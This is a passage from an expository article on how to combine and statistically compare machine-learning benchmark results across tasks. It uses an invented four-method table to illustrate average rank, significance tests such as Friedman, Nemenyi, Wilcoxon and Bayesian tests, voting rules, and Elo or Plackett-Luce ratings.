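- **Near-consensus.** Any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

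The invented table is single-peaked if each cell is treated as a voter and the methods are placed in the order A, B, C, D. The maths and code cells rank the methods A, B, C, D, and the safety cells rank them B, C, D, A. In both rankings, methods on the same side of the top one rank lower the further they are from it.

The researchers tested how often real data fit these patterns, using HELM's results on MMLU. They combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics, which gave 3,486 settings. In 46.5% of them, at least one of the patterns held in all 57 subjects. Single-peaked rankings were the most common, at 40.9%, and near-consensus was the least common, at 13.2%. The patterns are sufficient but not necessary for pairwise majority to give a consistent order, which it did in 93.7% of the individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

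This is a partial answer to Arrow's theorem, and it is weaker for tables like the one in this example. The voters were metrics, not benchmarks, and four of the six metrics measured accuracy in slightly different ways. Single-peakedness held in every subject in 99% of settings when a set used only metrics from those four, but in 33% when the set included speed or length. The patterns also became rarer as the number of models grew, and most model sets had only three to five members.

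On another collection, OpenML, only 4 of 80 datasets fitted any of the patterns, though 40 still gave a consistent ranking. Consistency is easiest when the voters largely agree, which is also when a summary across benchmarks adds least.

### Resistance to cheating

Mean win rate has the drawback of depending on which methods are compared, but it is resistant to cheating. Gordienko and colleagues' *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* measures this resistance as the number of tasks a developer would have to train a model on to move it into first place.

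The invented table shows why the rules differ. Suppose the developer of D could cheat to get a perfect score on one cell at a time. By mean score, the developer would need to cheat on only one cell, since raising D's 39 on code with backbone X to 100 brings it level with B at 66.0. By average rank, the developer would have to cheat on three of the four maths and code cells to bring D level with B, at 2.17. Each of these cells moves D up three places and B down one, which closes 4 of the 12 places between their rank totals.

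The two real leaderboards show the same difference. These are the median numbers of tasks a developer would need:

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The paper also proves that finding the smallest set of tasks is NP-hard under the Borda count, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. But standard software found exact answers for both leaderboards, so this difficulty offers little protection in practice.

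The medians describe a typical model, but models near the top are most likely to benefit from cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, under mean score, 0.98% of models could reach first place by cheating on five or fewer tasks, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority is therefore harder to rig than mean win rate for models near the top.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation keeps the set of competing models fixed, so it leaves out the easiest way to move up a table based on ranks, which is to add more models. In the example above, A overtook B after a slightly weaker copy of A was added, although none of A's scores improved. Mean score is easier to inflate by training on the test questions, but adding other models doesn't affect it.

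Which weakness matters more depends on the size of the table and who controls it. Adding one method can change the gap between two others by at most one place in average rank. With four methods, average ranks can only range from 1 to 4, so one place is a third of the scale. With 4,507 models, one place is almost nothing, although a developer who can submit hundreds of variants could still have an effect. On a large public leaderboard that limits submissions, it may therefore matter more that win rates resist cheating than that they depend on the comparison set. In a research paper, the table is usually small and the authors choose every row, so dependence on the comparison set is the greater danger.

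Readers can check a small table by deleting one method at a time and recalculating the average ranks. In the invented table, deleting either C or D removes B's lead over A, and deleting both puts A ahead.

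## Significance tests on average ranks

Even when the comparison set stays the same, a gap in average rank can be due to chance. B leads A over six cells, with an average rank of 1.67 against 2.00, but A might have led over six other cells. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommended what became the standard check, which first tests whether the methods differ at all and then looks for the pairs that differ.

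Both steps treat each dataset, or cell, as one independent observation, so the sample size is the number of cells, not the number of questions or runs. The calculations for the invented table do the same, although results from two backbones on the same benchmark may not be independent.

### The Friedman test

The null hypothesis of the *Friedman test* is that all methods are equally good. Every order of the methods within a cell would then be equally likely, and each average rank should be close to the middle rank, which is 2.5 for four methods. The test statistic measures how far the average ranks spread around the middle. For *k* methods, *N* cells and average ranks *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, it is

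χ² = 12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × [*R*₁² + … + *R*ₖ² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4].

In the invented table, the squared average ranks add up to 27.33. Subtracting 25 leaves 2.33, and multiplying by 72/20 gives a statistic of 8.4. If the methods were equally good, the statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, and a value of 8.4 or more would have a probability of about 0.04.

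Demšar's rule of thumb is that this approximation needs more than ten datasets and more than five methods. Smaller tables need exact critical values. For four methods and six cells, the exact threshold at the 0.05 level is 7.6, so the result is still significant.

The statistic reaches its maximum, *N*(*k* − 1), when the methods rank in the same order in every cell. The maximum for this table is 18, and 8.4 is 47% of it. The remaining fraction, 0.53, is the table's diversity by the formula Zhang and Hardt use. The Friedman test is less likely to find a difference when the order varies more from cell to cell.

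Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that the Friedman statistic is too conservative, which means that it misses real differences too often. Their correction is

*F* = (*N* − 1)χ² / (*N*(*k* − 1) − χ²).

For the invented table, this is 5 × 8.4 / (18 − 8.4) = 4.375. Comparing it with an F distribution with *k* − 1 = 3 and (*k* − 1)(*N* − 1) = 15 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.02. The team can reject the hypothesis that all four methods are equally good, but it does not yet know which ones differ.

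### The critical difference and its diagram

The second step is the *Nemenyi test*. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one *critical difference* apart:

critical difference = *q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1) / (6*N*)).

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two average ranks when every ordering of the methods is equally likely. The factor *q* is meant to keep the probability of at least one false positive among all the pairs, called the *family-wise error rate*, at 5%. It increases with the number of methods, from 1.960 for two to 2.569 for four and 3.164 for ten, because more methods mean more pairs that could produce a false positive.

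With four methods and six cells, the critical difference is 2.569 × √(20/36) = 1.91. The average ranks of B and D are 2.00 apart, so B and D differ significantly. No other pair does, since the next largest gap is 1.67, between A and D.

Demšar introduced a diagram for such results. It places the methods along a line by average rank and draws a bar under each group whose members do not differ significantly:

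```
1         2         3         4
|---------|---------|---------|
       B  A      C         D
       ===========
          ==================
```

(Demšar's own diagrams put the best method on the right.) One bar joins B, A and C, and the other joins A, C and D, so no bar joins B and D.

A bar means only that the data are insufficient to separate the methods, though readers often take it to mean that the methods perform equally well. If they did, A would equal both B and D, so B and D would equal each other, but they are the one pair that the test separates. Demšar calls it "statistical nonsense" to conclude that a method belongs to two different groups.

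With few cells, the data are nearly always insufficient to show a significant difference. *MARS* (2026), which proposes a different rank statistic, notes that the Nemenyi test often misses differences when there are few datasets, because it applies a single threshold to all pairs. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven methods on six datasets, which gives a critical difference of 3.68, although the best and worst possible average ranks are only 6 apart. The critical difference shrinks with the square root of the number of cells, so the team would need about 198 cells for the gap of 0.33 between A and B to become significant.

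The two steps can also give conflicting results. Demšar compares four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. The Friedman test is significant, but the average ranks of the best and worst versions differ by 1.18, less than the critical difference of 1.25. We can therefore conclude only that some of the versions differ.

The result changes if the researcher plans only to test whether tuning improves the basic version. That takes three comparisons instead of six, so the threshold falls to 1.16, and the version with both settings tuned is significantly better than the basic one. Demšar therefore advises against comparing all pairs when the real question is whether a new method beats the existing ones.

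### Three examples of inconsistent results

Like average rank, the Nemenyi test depends on which methods are included in the comparison. Benavoli and colleagues give three examples and recommend abandoning the test for this reason.

In the first, two algorithms, P and Q, have mirror-image results on 20 datasets, and three more algorithms join the comparison:

| Algorithm | Accuracy on datasets 1–10 | Accuracy on datasets 11–20 | Average rank among all five |
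|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Q | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |
| R | 55 | 45 | 4.5 |
| S | 60 | 85 | 2.5 |
| T | 65 | 90 | 1.5 |

When P and Q are compared only with each other, each wins ten datasets, always by 30 points, and the p-value is 1. Adding R, S and T to the table puts the average ranks of P and Q 1.5 apart. This happens because all three added algorithms fall between P and Q on the datasets where Q wins, and none does where P wins, so each of Q's wins counts for four places and each of P's for only one. The threshold is about 1.4, so the difference counts as significant even though P and Q are exactly tied head to head.

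In the second example, adding algorithms to the comparison hides a real difference. The scores of two algorithms vary across datasets with a standard deviation of 1, and one algorithm is better by 1.5 on average. With 20 datasets, a test on these two alone has a *power* of 0.94, meaning that it detects the difference in 94% of simulated studies. Benavoli and colleagues then add three much stronger algorithms. These rank above the first two on almost every dataset, so the gap in average rank between the first two stays the same, but the formula's standard error grows by a factor of √5 and the power falls to 0.046. The better of the two now has to win on all 20 datasets for the difference to be significant, whereas 15 wins were enough before.

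The third example uses real results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets to compare naive Bayes with an extension of it called hidden naive Bayes. When the table also includes a decision tree called J48 and another relative of naive Bayes, AODE, the difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes is significant, with a test statistic of 3.06 against a threshold of 2.64. When J48 graft, a variant of J48, replaces AODE, the statistic drops to 2.46 and the difference is no longer significant. The difference is significant with seven of the ten pairs that can be added from the other five classifiers.

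The threshold also assumes that every order of the methods is equally likely, an assumption the first step has already rejected. As a result, if one method differs from several others that are equally good, the probability of a false positive among the equal ones can exceed 5%.

### Pairwise tests with Holm's correction

Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the scores of the two methods being compared. The simplest is the *sign test*, which counts the cells each method wins. A beats B in four of the six cells. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven 69% of the time, so the p-value is 0.69.

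The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also takes some account of the size of the differences. It works in three steps:

1. Calculate the difference between the two methods in each cell. For A minus B, the differences are +1, +1, +1, +1, −20 and −20.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring the signs. The four differences of 1 share places 1 to 4 and get 2.5 each. The two differences of 20 share places 5 and 6 and get 5.5 each.
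3. Add up the ranks for each sign. The positive differences total 10 and the negative ones 11.

Both totals are very close to 10.5, the value expected if A and B were equally good, and the exact p-value is 0.81. The test gives no evidence of a difference between A and B, but A is 20 points worse on safety, so they are not interchangeable.

The Wilcoxon test is more powerful than the sign test, but unlike the sign test, it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically around their centre. Four small gains and two large losses hardly look symmetric, though six cells are too few to check.

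| Pair | Gap in average rank | Cells won | Difference in mean score | Wilcoxon p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.33 | 4–2 | −6.0 | 0.81 |
| A and C | 0.67 | 4–2 | −0.7 | 0.94 |
| A and D | 1.67 | 4–2 | +4.2 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 1.00 | 6–0 | +5.3 | 0.031 |
| B and D | 2.00 | 6–0 | +10.2 | 0.031 |
| C and D | 1.00 | 6–0 | +4.8 | 0.031 |

The Nemenyi test puts A and D closer to a significant difference than B and C, while the Wilcoxon test gives the opposite order. B beats C in all six cells, but their average ranks differ by only 1.00 because no other method ever comes between them. A beats D in four cells and loses the other two, but their average ranks differ by 1.67.

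Six p-values also give six chances of a false positive. Demšar describes papers that run all 21 pairwise tests on seven algorithms. Even if the algorithms were equally good, such a paper would find about one significant difference on average. *Holm's correction* limits this risk. The researcher sorts the p-values of the *m* comparisons, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. That comparison and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

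The correction is hard to pass with a small table. If one method wins all *N* cells, the two-sided p-value is 2/2ᴺ, the smallest possible. For five cells this is 0.0625, so no result on fewer than six cells can reach 0.05. (Demšar's table of critical values for the sign test lists five wins out of five as significant, but that is correct only for a one-sided test.) For six cells the smallest p-value is 0.031, but Holm's correction for six pairs requires 0.0083, so no pair in the invented table can pass, however large the differences are. The team would need at least eight cells, with the same winner in all of them.

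*An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful corrections for comparing all pairs of methods. But no correction can lower a p-value below its uncorrected value, so five cells are still too few.

In *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) compared 12 ways of handling missing data on 13 prediction tasks, and their results show how much depends on these choices. With so many methods, the critical difference is about 4.6 places, and almost none of the differences between their preferred method, MIA, and the others were significant in the Nemenyi test. In one-sided Wilcoxon tests on the smallest training sets, MIA was significantly better than all eight other methods with a similar design. After a Bonferroni correction,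 which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for every test, only three of the eight differences were still significant.

Holm's correction also makes a pair's result depend on the rest of the table again, because the other pairs affect its threshold. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues tested four time series classifiers alongside each possible set of four others from a pool of 19. The p-values for the original four never changed, but the correction produced four different sets of significantly different pairs among them. The most common set appeared in only 1,876 of the 3,876 cases.

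They therefore argue against any correction. With a correction, a developer who wants to claim that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best existing one can just add enough other methods to the table. A proper correction would also have to count every variant that the developers tried and discarded, which is not feasible. But without any correction, a paper that compares dozens of pairs of methods will contain false positives. A sensible compromise is to decide before the experiment which few comparisons matter and correct only for those.

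### The multi-comparison matrix

In many current diagrams, the bars come from Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, but average rank still determines the order of the methods. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose replacing the diagram with a *multi-comparison matrix*. It has a row and a column for each method, and each entry gives the difference in mean score between two methods, the counts of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. By default, mean score determines the order of the rows and columns.

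For A and B, the entry would be −6.0, 4/0/2 and 0.81. This shows that A wins more often, B is better on average, and the Wilcoxon test finds no significant difference between them. Adding or removing C and D does not change these numbers or the order of A and B.

The matrix also makes it harder to confuse the significance of a difference with its size. In one example covering 108 datasets, H-InceptionTime beats InceptionTime by an average of 0.33 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.049. ROCKET's average lead over InceptionTime is larger, at 0.41 points, but its p-value is 0.15.

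However, the difference in mean score, unlike average ranks, is meaningful only if the benchmarks share a scale. The p-values also need caution because, as Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out, researchers often choose methods and settings for their performance on the benchmark, so its datasets are not a fresh sample. They recommend treating the p-value as a description of how consistently two methods differ on these datasets, not as a prediction for new ones.

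### Bayesian tests

A p-value cannot show that two methods are equally good, and it is not the probability that one is better. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) proposes Bayesian tests that estimate the probability that one method is better and the probability that the two are practically equivalent. The researcher first chooses a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of differences too small to matter. For accuracy, the paper suggests one percentage point in either direction.

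The Bayesian sign test then counts the cells where the first method is better by more than this margin, those where the second is, and those where the two are practically equivalent. From these counts and a weak prior, it calculates the probability that each outcome is the most common one among cells of the same kind. B is better than A in two cells, and the methods are equivalent in four, since A's leads of one point are just within the margin. The prior from *Time for a Change* adds half a cell to the equivalent count, which gives probabilities of 86% for practical equivalence, 14% for B and zero for A.

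The Bayesian signed-rank test averages the differences from every pair of cells before sorting them, so B's large leads have more influence. It gives a 51% probability that the methods are practically equivalent and a 49% probability that B is better. Neither version reaches the 95% usually required for a decision, but both are more informative than a p-value of 0.81.

The zero for A deserves little trust, because it only means that A does not lead by more than one point in any cell. It also depends on the margin, since all four of A's narrow leads would count as wins if the margin were half a point.

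On real data, Bayesian tests can lead to different conclusions from the Wilcoxon test, whether or not the Wilcoxon result is significant. Across 54 datasets, the Wilcoxon test finds a significant difference between J48 and J48 graft (p < 0.001), but the Bayesian signed-rank test gives a probability of almost 1 that they are practically equivalent, because the difference is consistent but tiny. For AODE and hidden naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon p-value of 0.654 supports no conclusion, while the Bayesian test gives a 96% probability of practical equivalence.

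### One score per cell

All of these tests use a single score per method and cell, without accounting for how noisy that score is. Demšar says that the procedure does not record the variance of the scores and only assumes that they are reliable. *MDL-GBG* (2026), which compares eight clustering methods, ran its stochastic methods 20 times on each dataset but ranked only the means for the Friedman and Nemenyi tests, so the tests did not account for variation between the 20 runs.

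In the invented table, each score is the mean of three runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the difference between two methods in a cell has a standard error of 1.6 points. A's one-point leads over B are smaller than this, but each still gives A a better rank. The Friedman statistic would be 8.4 whether the standard deviation was 0.1 points or 10.

Demšar defends the tests by arguing that the variation that matters is between datasets. If one algorithm beat another on all 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin, it would be absurd to attribute every win to luck. Noise that is independent from cell to cell mostly makes real differences harder to detect, and does not by itself favour either method. But the tests give precisely measured and noisy cells the same weight, and a significant result does not show which individual leads would persist in a rerun.

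Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, developed a test that does use the variation within datasets. In their model, each dataset has its own noise level and its own true difference between the two methods, and the true differences come from a common distribution. The model pulls the estimates for individual datasets towards their overall mean. In simulations with five datasets, this roughly halved the mean squared error compared with averaging the results on each dataset.

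Taking noise into account can change the conclusion. When *Time for a Change* compares AODE with J48 on the 54 datasets, the Bayesian signed-rank test gives a 91% probability that AODE is practically better. The hierarchical model gives only a 46% probability that AODE is practically better and a 51% probability that the two are practically equivalent. Benavoli and colleagues attribute such disagreements to results that vary widely within datasets.

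The hierarchical model is also more cautious. Corani and colleagues simulated two classifiers whose accuracy differed by a negligible half a point on average. With 50 datasets, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in about 25% of the simulations. The hierarchical model never did, and in about 40% it correctly indicated that the classifiers were equivalent. However, it has less power when the true difference is only slightly larger than the margin of one point.

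The model compares two methods at a time and was designed for cross-validation, in which the training sets of different runs overlap. A team with independent runs would have to change the part that accounts for this overlap. The model also needs the individual results from every dataset, so readers cannot apply it to a paper that reports only means.

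## Other ways to combine results across benchmarks

In the invented table, B has the best average rank, the best mean score and the best median score. Yet A beats every other method in four of the six cells, and some rules therefore put A first. Nine rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 2.00 | **1.67** | 2.67 | 3.67 | How many rivals beat it in a typical cell? |
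| Mean score | 60.0 | **66.0** | 60.7 | 55.8 | What score should a user expect in a random cell? |
| Mean rescaled score | 0.67 | **0.94** | 0.50 | 0.14 | How close does it come to the best method? |
| Median score | 61.0 | **65.5** | 60.5 | 55.0 | What score does it reach in half of the cells? |
| Interquartile mean | 60.3 | **66.3** | 61.5 | 56.3 | What does it score, leaving out its extremes? |
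| Copeland score | **+3** | +1 | −1 | −3 | Does it beat each rival in most cells? |
| Kemeny position | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | Where does it stand in the order that contradicts the fewest head-to-head results? |
| Elo rating | 1000 | **1077** | 854 | 596 | How likely is it to beat a given rival? |
| Estimated chance of first place | **59%** | 37% | 4% | 0% | How likely is it to come first in a new cell? |

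### Mean scores and rescaled scores

The mean score gives a point the same weight on every benchmark, so B's two 20-point leads on safety easily outweigh its four one-point deficits. A method can therefore have the best mean without scoring highest on most benchmarks.

Another paper titled *Position* (Oh, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards. In 20.5% of pairs on a leaderboard for vision-language models, the model with the better mean won at most 60% of the tasks. The share was 60.4% on a leaderboard for time series forecasting and 38% to 47% on the three parts of TabArena.

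Oh also counted how many datasets one would have to remove to reverse the order of two models. On every leaderboard, removing a fifth of the datasets or fewer could reverse the order of at least 32% of pairs. B's lead over A is harder to reverse, because only removing both safety cells, a third of the table, would do it.

When benchmarks use different scales, researchers often rescale the scores before averaging them:

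rescaled score = (score − low) / (high − low).

The reference points *low* and *high* are fixed for each benchmark. On Atari video games, for example, they are usually the scores of a random player and an average human.

The formula implicitly weights each benchmark. One point of the original score becomes 1/(high − low), so a point counts for more on benchmarks where the two reference scores are close together. In the difference between two methods' normalized scores, the lower reference score cancels out, so the reference scores affect the comparison only through the distance between them.

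The rescaled scores in the table above use the lowest and highest method scores in each cell as reference points. With backbone X, these are 9 points apart on code and 20 points apart on safety, so a point of code counts 2.2 times as much as a point of safety. As a result, A leads C by 0.67 to 0.50, although C has the higher mean score. If the team instead used 50 and 100 as reference points on safety, because guessing would score 50, and 0 and 100 on the other benchmarks, a point of safety would count twice as much as a point on any other benchmark. C would then lead A by 0.53 to 0.47.

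B stays first either way. A would overtake it only if a point of maths or code counted more than ten times as much as a point of safety.

If the reference points come from the scores of the methods being compared, the result also depends on which methods are included. If the table contained only A and B, the winner of each cell would get 1 and the loser 0, and A would lead by an average of 0.67 to 0.33.

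Fixed reference points avoid this problem, but a few benchmarks can still dominate the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two algorithms with rescaled scores above 50 on the Atari game James Bond, where 1 is human level. In a suite of 55 games, such a score alone adds more than 0.9 to an algorithm's mean, while human-level play on all 55 would give a mean of 1.

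Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem with Procgen, a suite of 16 games. Papers had divided each score by the score of PPO, a standard algorithm. This gives the most weight to games where PPO scores low, so the mean depended heavily on a small fraction of the games. Agarwal and colleagues recommend rescaling scores by each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

The choice of metric can also weight some datasets more than others. One leaderboard Oh examined scores the same forecasting models on the same datasets by both absolute and squared error. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so a single unusual dataset can dominate the mean. The model with the better mean won no more than 60% of datasets in 46% of model pairs under absolute error, and in 60% of pairs under squared error.

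### Medians, interquartile means and performance profiles

The *median* is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores if there is an even number of them. One extreme result can't move it far, but the exact values of most other scores don't affect it either. A's median is 61, the average of 60 and 62, and it would stay the same if A's two code scores fell to zero.

The *interquartile mean* leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest, which makes it a compromise between the mean and the median. Agarwal and colleagues, who popularised it in machine learning, pool the individual runs from all tasks before removing the extremes. The invented table has only cell means, and each method's six don't divide evenly into quarters, so the figures above leave out each method's lowest and highest cell.

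C is ahead of A on this measure but behind it on the median. Neither result deserves much weight, because when benchmarks differ in difficulty, trimming can remove the hardest and easiest benchmarks instead of a method's unusual results. All four methods score lowest on code with backbone X, so that cell drops out of the comparison. A's safety scores of 60 and 64 stay in because they are ordinary for A, even though every other method did better there.

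A *performance profile* is a curve that shows, for every threshold, the share of runs that score above it, so the results don't have to be reduced to a single number. With the six cell means in place of individual runs, B and C are each above 65 in three cells, D in two and A in one. The curve's height is one half at the median, and the area under it equals the mean if no score is negative.

If one method's curve is never below another's and is sometimes above it, the first method is better by any reasonable standard that depends only on the distribution of scores. B dominates C in this sense. B's curve is also above A's at most thresholds, but not at 54.5, which A exceeds in five cells and B in only four. Agarwal and colleagues note that curves usually cross like this when there are many tasks.

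A profile sorts each method's scores separately, so it doesn't show which scores came from the same cell. Readers can't tell from the curves that A beat B in four of the six cells.

For users who need a method to be good enough everywhere, Agarwal and colleagues suggest the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which a method falls short of a target. Scores above the target get no extra credit. With a target of 60, A has the smallest gap, 2.8 points against B's 3.2, because its safety scores already reach the target. With a target of 70, B's gap is 8.0 and A's is 10.2. Since the choice of target can change which method looks better, it needs a justification from outside the table.

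The worst case also depends on whether one looks at a method's score or its gap to the best method in each cell. A's lowest score is 48 and B's is 47, both on code with backbone X, where every method scores lowest. However, A is up to 20 points behind the best method in a cell, while B is never more than one point behind.

### Majority rules and the Kemeny consensus

*Copeland's method* gives a method one point for each rival that it beats in more cells than it loses, and subtracts one point for each rival that beats it by the same measure. A beats each of B, C and D by four cells to two, so its score is +3. Voting theorists call a candidate that beats every other in this way the *Condorcet winner*.

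A and B change places because the rules count A's two bad cells differently. Average rank counts every head-to-head loss. A loses to all three rivals in both safety cells, so each cell adds three losses, for a total of six. B loses only to A, in four cells, for a total of four. Dividing these totals by the six cells and adding 1 gives average ranks of 2.00 for A and 1.67 for B.

Copeland's method considers one rival at a time, so it makes no difference how many rivals beat A in the same cell.

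Pavão lists a *majority criterion*, which requires that a candidate ranked first by more than half of the judges win. A comes first in four of the six cells but doesn't win by average rank or mean score, so both methods violate the criterion here. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the comparison. A team choosing between A and B for maths and code has reason to care about the majority, but a team that needs a safe model does not. Copeland's method also discards information that average rank keeps, since it counts a win by four cells to two the same as a win by six to none.

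The *Kemeny consensus* is the order of all the methods that contradicts the fewest head-to-head results within the cells. Here it is A, B, C, D, which contradicts no results in the four maths and code cells and three in each of the two safety cells (A's losses to B, C and D), for a total of six. The order by average rank, B, A, C, D, contradicts one result in each maths or code cell and two in each safety cell, for a total of eight.

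No order has fewer than six contradictions. The Kemeny consensus matches the pairwise majority order whenever the majorities are consistent, and it still produces an order when they form a cycle.

According to Pavão, average rank and the Kemeny consensus both find the order closest to the rankings in the cells, but they measure distance differently. The Kemeny consensus counts reversed pairs, whereas average rank uses the Spearman distance, which sums the squares of the methods' changes in position. Moving method A from first place to fourth reverses three pairs, but A's change in position alone adds nine to the Spearman distance. Average rank therefore avoids placing a method far from where any cell ranks it.

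Finding the Kemeny consensus is NP-hard in general, though a computer can easily check the 24 possible orders of four methods. Colombo and colleagues treat the Kemeny consensus as the ideal and use the Borda count, which gives the same order as average rank, as a fast approximation. The Borda order never has more than five times as many contradictions as the Kemeny order, but the two can put different methods first. In the invented table, the Borda order has only two more contradictions than the Kemeny order, but it puts B first instead of A.

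Even among rules that give points for places, the result depends on how many points each place gets. Rofin and colleagues include the *plurality rule*, which counts only first places, and the *Dowdall rule*, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. A wins under both, with four first places to B's two and 4.5 Dowdall points to B's 4.0. B wins under the Borda count because that rule's points drop by the same amount from each place to the next.

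### Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings

The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each method a positive strength α and assumes that

probability that A beats B = α(A) / (α(A) + α(B)).

Software then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. *Elo ratings*, which come from chess, put these strengths on a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected win rate of 91%.

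The model, fitted to the 36 head-to-head results in the invented table, rates B 77 points above A and so predicts that A would beat B in 39% of cells. A actually won 67% of them. The model gives each method a single rating, so A's losses to C and D lower the same rating that is used to predict its results against B.

In a complete table, the fitted order depends only on each method's total number of wins, so it matches the order by average rank. The order also depends on which methods are compared. With only A and B in the table, A would be 120 points ahead.

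This can be confusing, because the model is often said to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, list that property among the advantages of the *Plackett-Luce model*, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. The property means that the odds between two methods depend only on those methods' strengths, but the estimates of those strengths also depend on the other methods, as the example shows.

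Painsky objects that rankings rarely have the structure the two models assume. For example, if the methods' scores were independent and normally distributed with different means, neither model could describe the resulting rankings exactly.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark of 51 datasets, uses Elo ratings for its main leaderboard. It adopted them from Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Elo ratings suit TabArena because, like average ranks, they need no common scale, and its datasets use three different metrics: one for yes-or-no predictions, one for choices among several classes and one for predicted numbers.

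A default random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, has a fixed rating of 1000. A model rated 1400 should beat it on about ten datasets out of eleven, but the rating does not show by how much.

Some models can't run on every dataset. TabPFNv2, which accepts at most 10,000 training examples, is compatible with only 33 of the 51. Erickson and colleagues therefore separately compare it with the other models on those 33 datasets, where it leads by a large margin. The public leaderboard includes every model and fills in the missing results.

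They call the leaderboard "just one view" of the results and warn that it wrongly suggests that lower-ranked models are unnecessary. In a simulation, a combination of all the models outperformed each individual model, and the highest-rated models did not always have the largest weights in the combination.

### What comparisons of the rules found

Testing which rule is best is hard because nobody knows the correct ranking of real systems, as Rofin and colleagues point out. Researchers have instead measured how much the rules disagree, how stable they are, or how well they predict new results.

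Colombo and colleagues compared how the Borda count and the mean score rank systems on GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, a suite of multilingual tasks. They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.92 for the 105 systems on GLUE, 0.91 for the 24 on SuperGLUE and 0.82 for the 15 on XTREME. Both methods ranked the same system first on each benchmark, but the third-best system on XTREME by mean score was only sixth by Borda count.

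The rules' results differed far more when the researchers started from scores on individual texts. They compared the mean, a Borda count over all texts at once, and a Borda count first within each metric and then across metrics. On eight of nine datasets, each of the three procedures produced a different winner.

They also removed tasks at random and checked how closely each rule's ranking on the remaining tasks matched its ranking on all of them. The Borda count was more stable than the mean. This test compares each rule only with itself, so it can't show that the more stable ranking is better.

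Rofin and colleagues applied more rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE, whose leaderboards include a human baseline. On GLUE, the human baseline ranked 15th by mean score but second under the plurality and Dowdall rules, because it was best on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, a model ranked first by mean score, but the human baseline ranked first under Copeland's method, plurality and Dowdall, so whether models had overtaken people depended partly on the rule.

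By contrast, the Borda count and the mean score put the same systems in the top five and the bottom seven of the 22 on SuperGLUE. The study nevertheless reports a Kendall's tau of only 0.24 between the two rankings, which can't be right because having those two groups in common guarantees a value of at least 0.34.

No system on SuperGLUE beat every other head to head when all tasks had equal weight. But 10 of the 22 systems lost to no other under some choice of task weights. The language model T5, for example, needed all of the weight split equally between two reading tasks. Someone who chose the weights after seeing the results could therefore have defended almost half of the systems as the best.

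Ghosh and colleagues treated every question in a benchmark as a voter and tested which rule came closest to the ranking by mean score, after rescaling numeric scores to run from 0 to 1. These are the values of Kendall's tau:

| Suite | Plackett-Luce | Bradley-Terry | Elo | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
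| VHELM (images and text) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| LMMs-Eval (images and text) | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Plackett-Luce did best on all four suites. It also gave nearly the same ranking after the researchers deleted 95% of the results at random, which matters when different models have answered different questions. The Borda count did worst on the two image suites, where the results were more varied and less complete.

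The poor results for Elo apply to its original form, which adjusts the ratings after each game. The final ratings can therefore depend on the order of the games, which is arbitrary in a benchmark. On HELM, the value for Elo varied by 0.13 between repetitions, while the Bradley-Terry ratings, which use all games at once, did not vary.

The test favours rules that give results similar to the mean score's, so it can't show that Plackett-Luce is better than the mean. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is "suboptimal" but say that real data provide no other standard. They also note that Plackett-Luce can violate pairwise majority, as its two-method version does in the invented table.

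Painsky avoids the need for a correct ranking by asking which method will come first on a new dataset. The simplest estimate is a method's share of past wins, which ignores second and third places. Painsky's alternative is

estimated chance of first place = (*w*₁ × firsts + *w*₂ × seconds + *w*₃ × thirds) / number of datasets.

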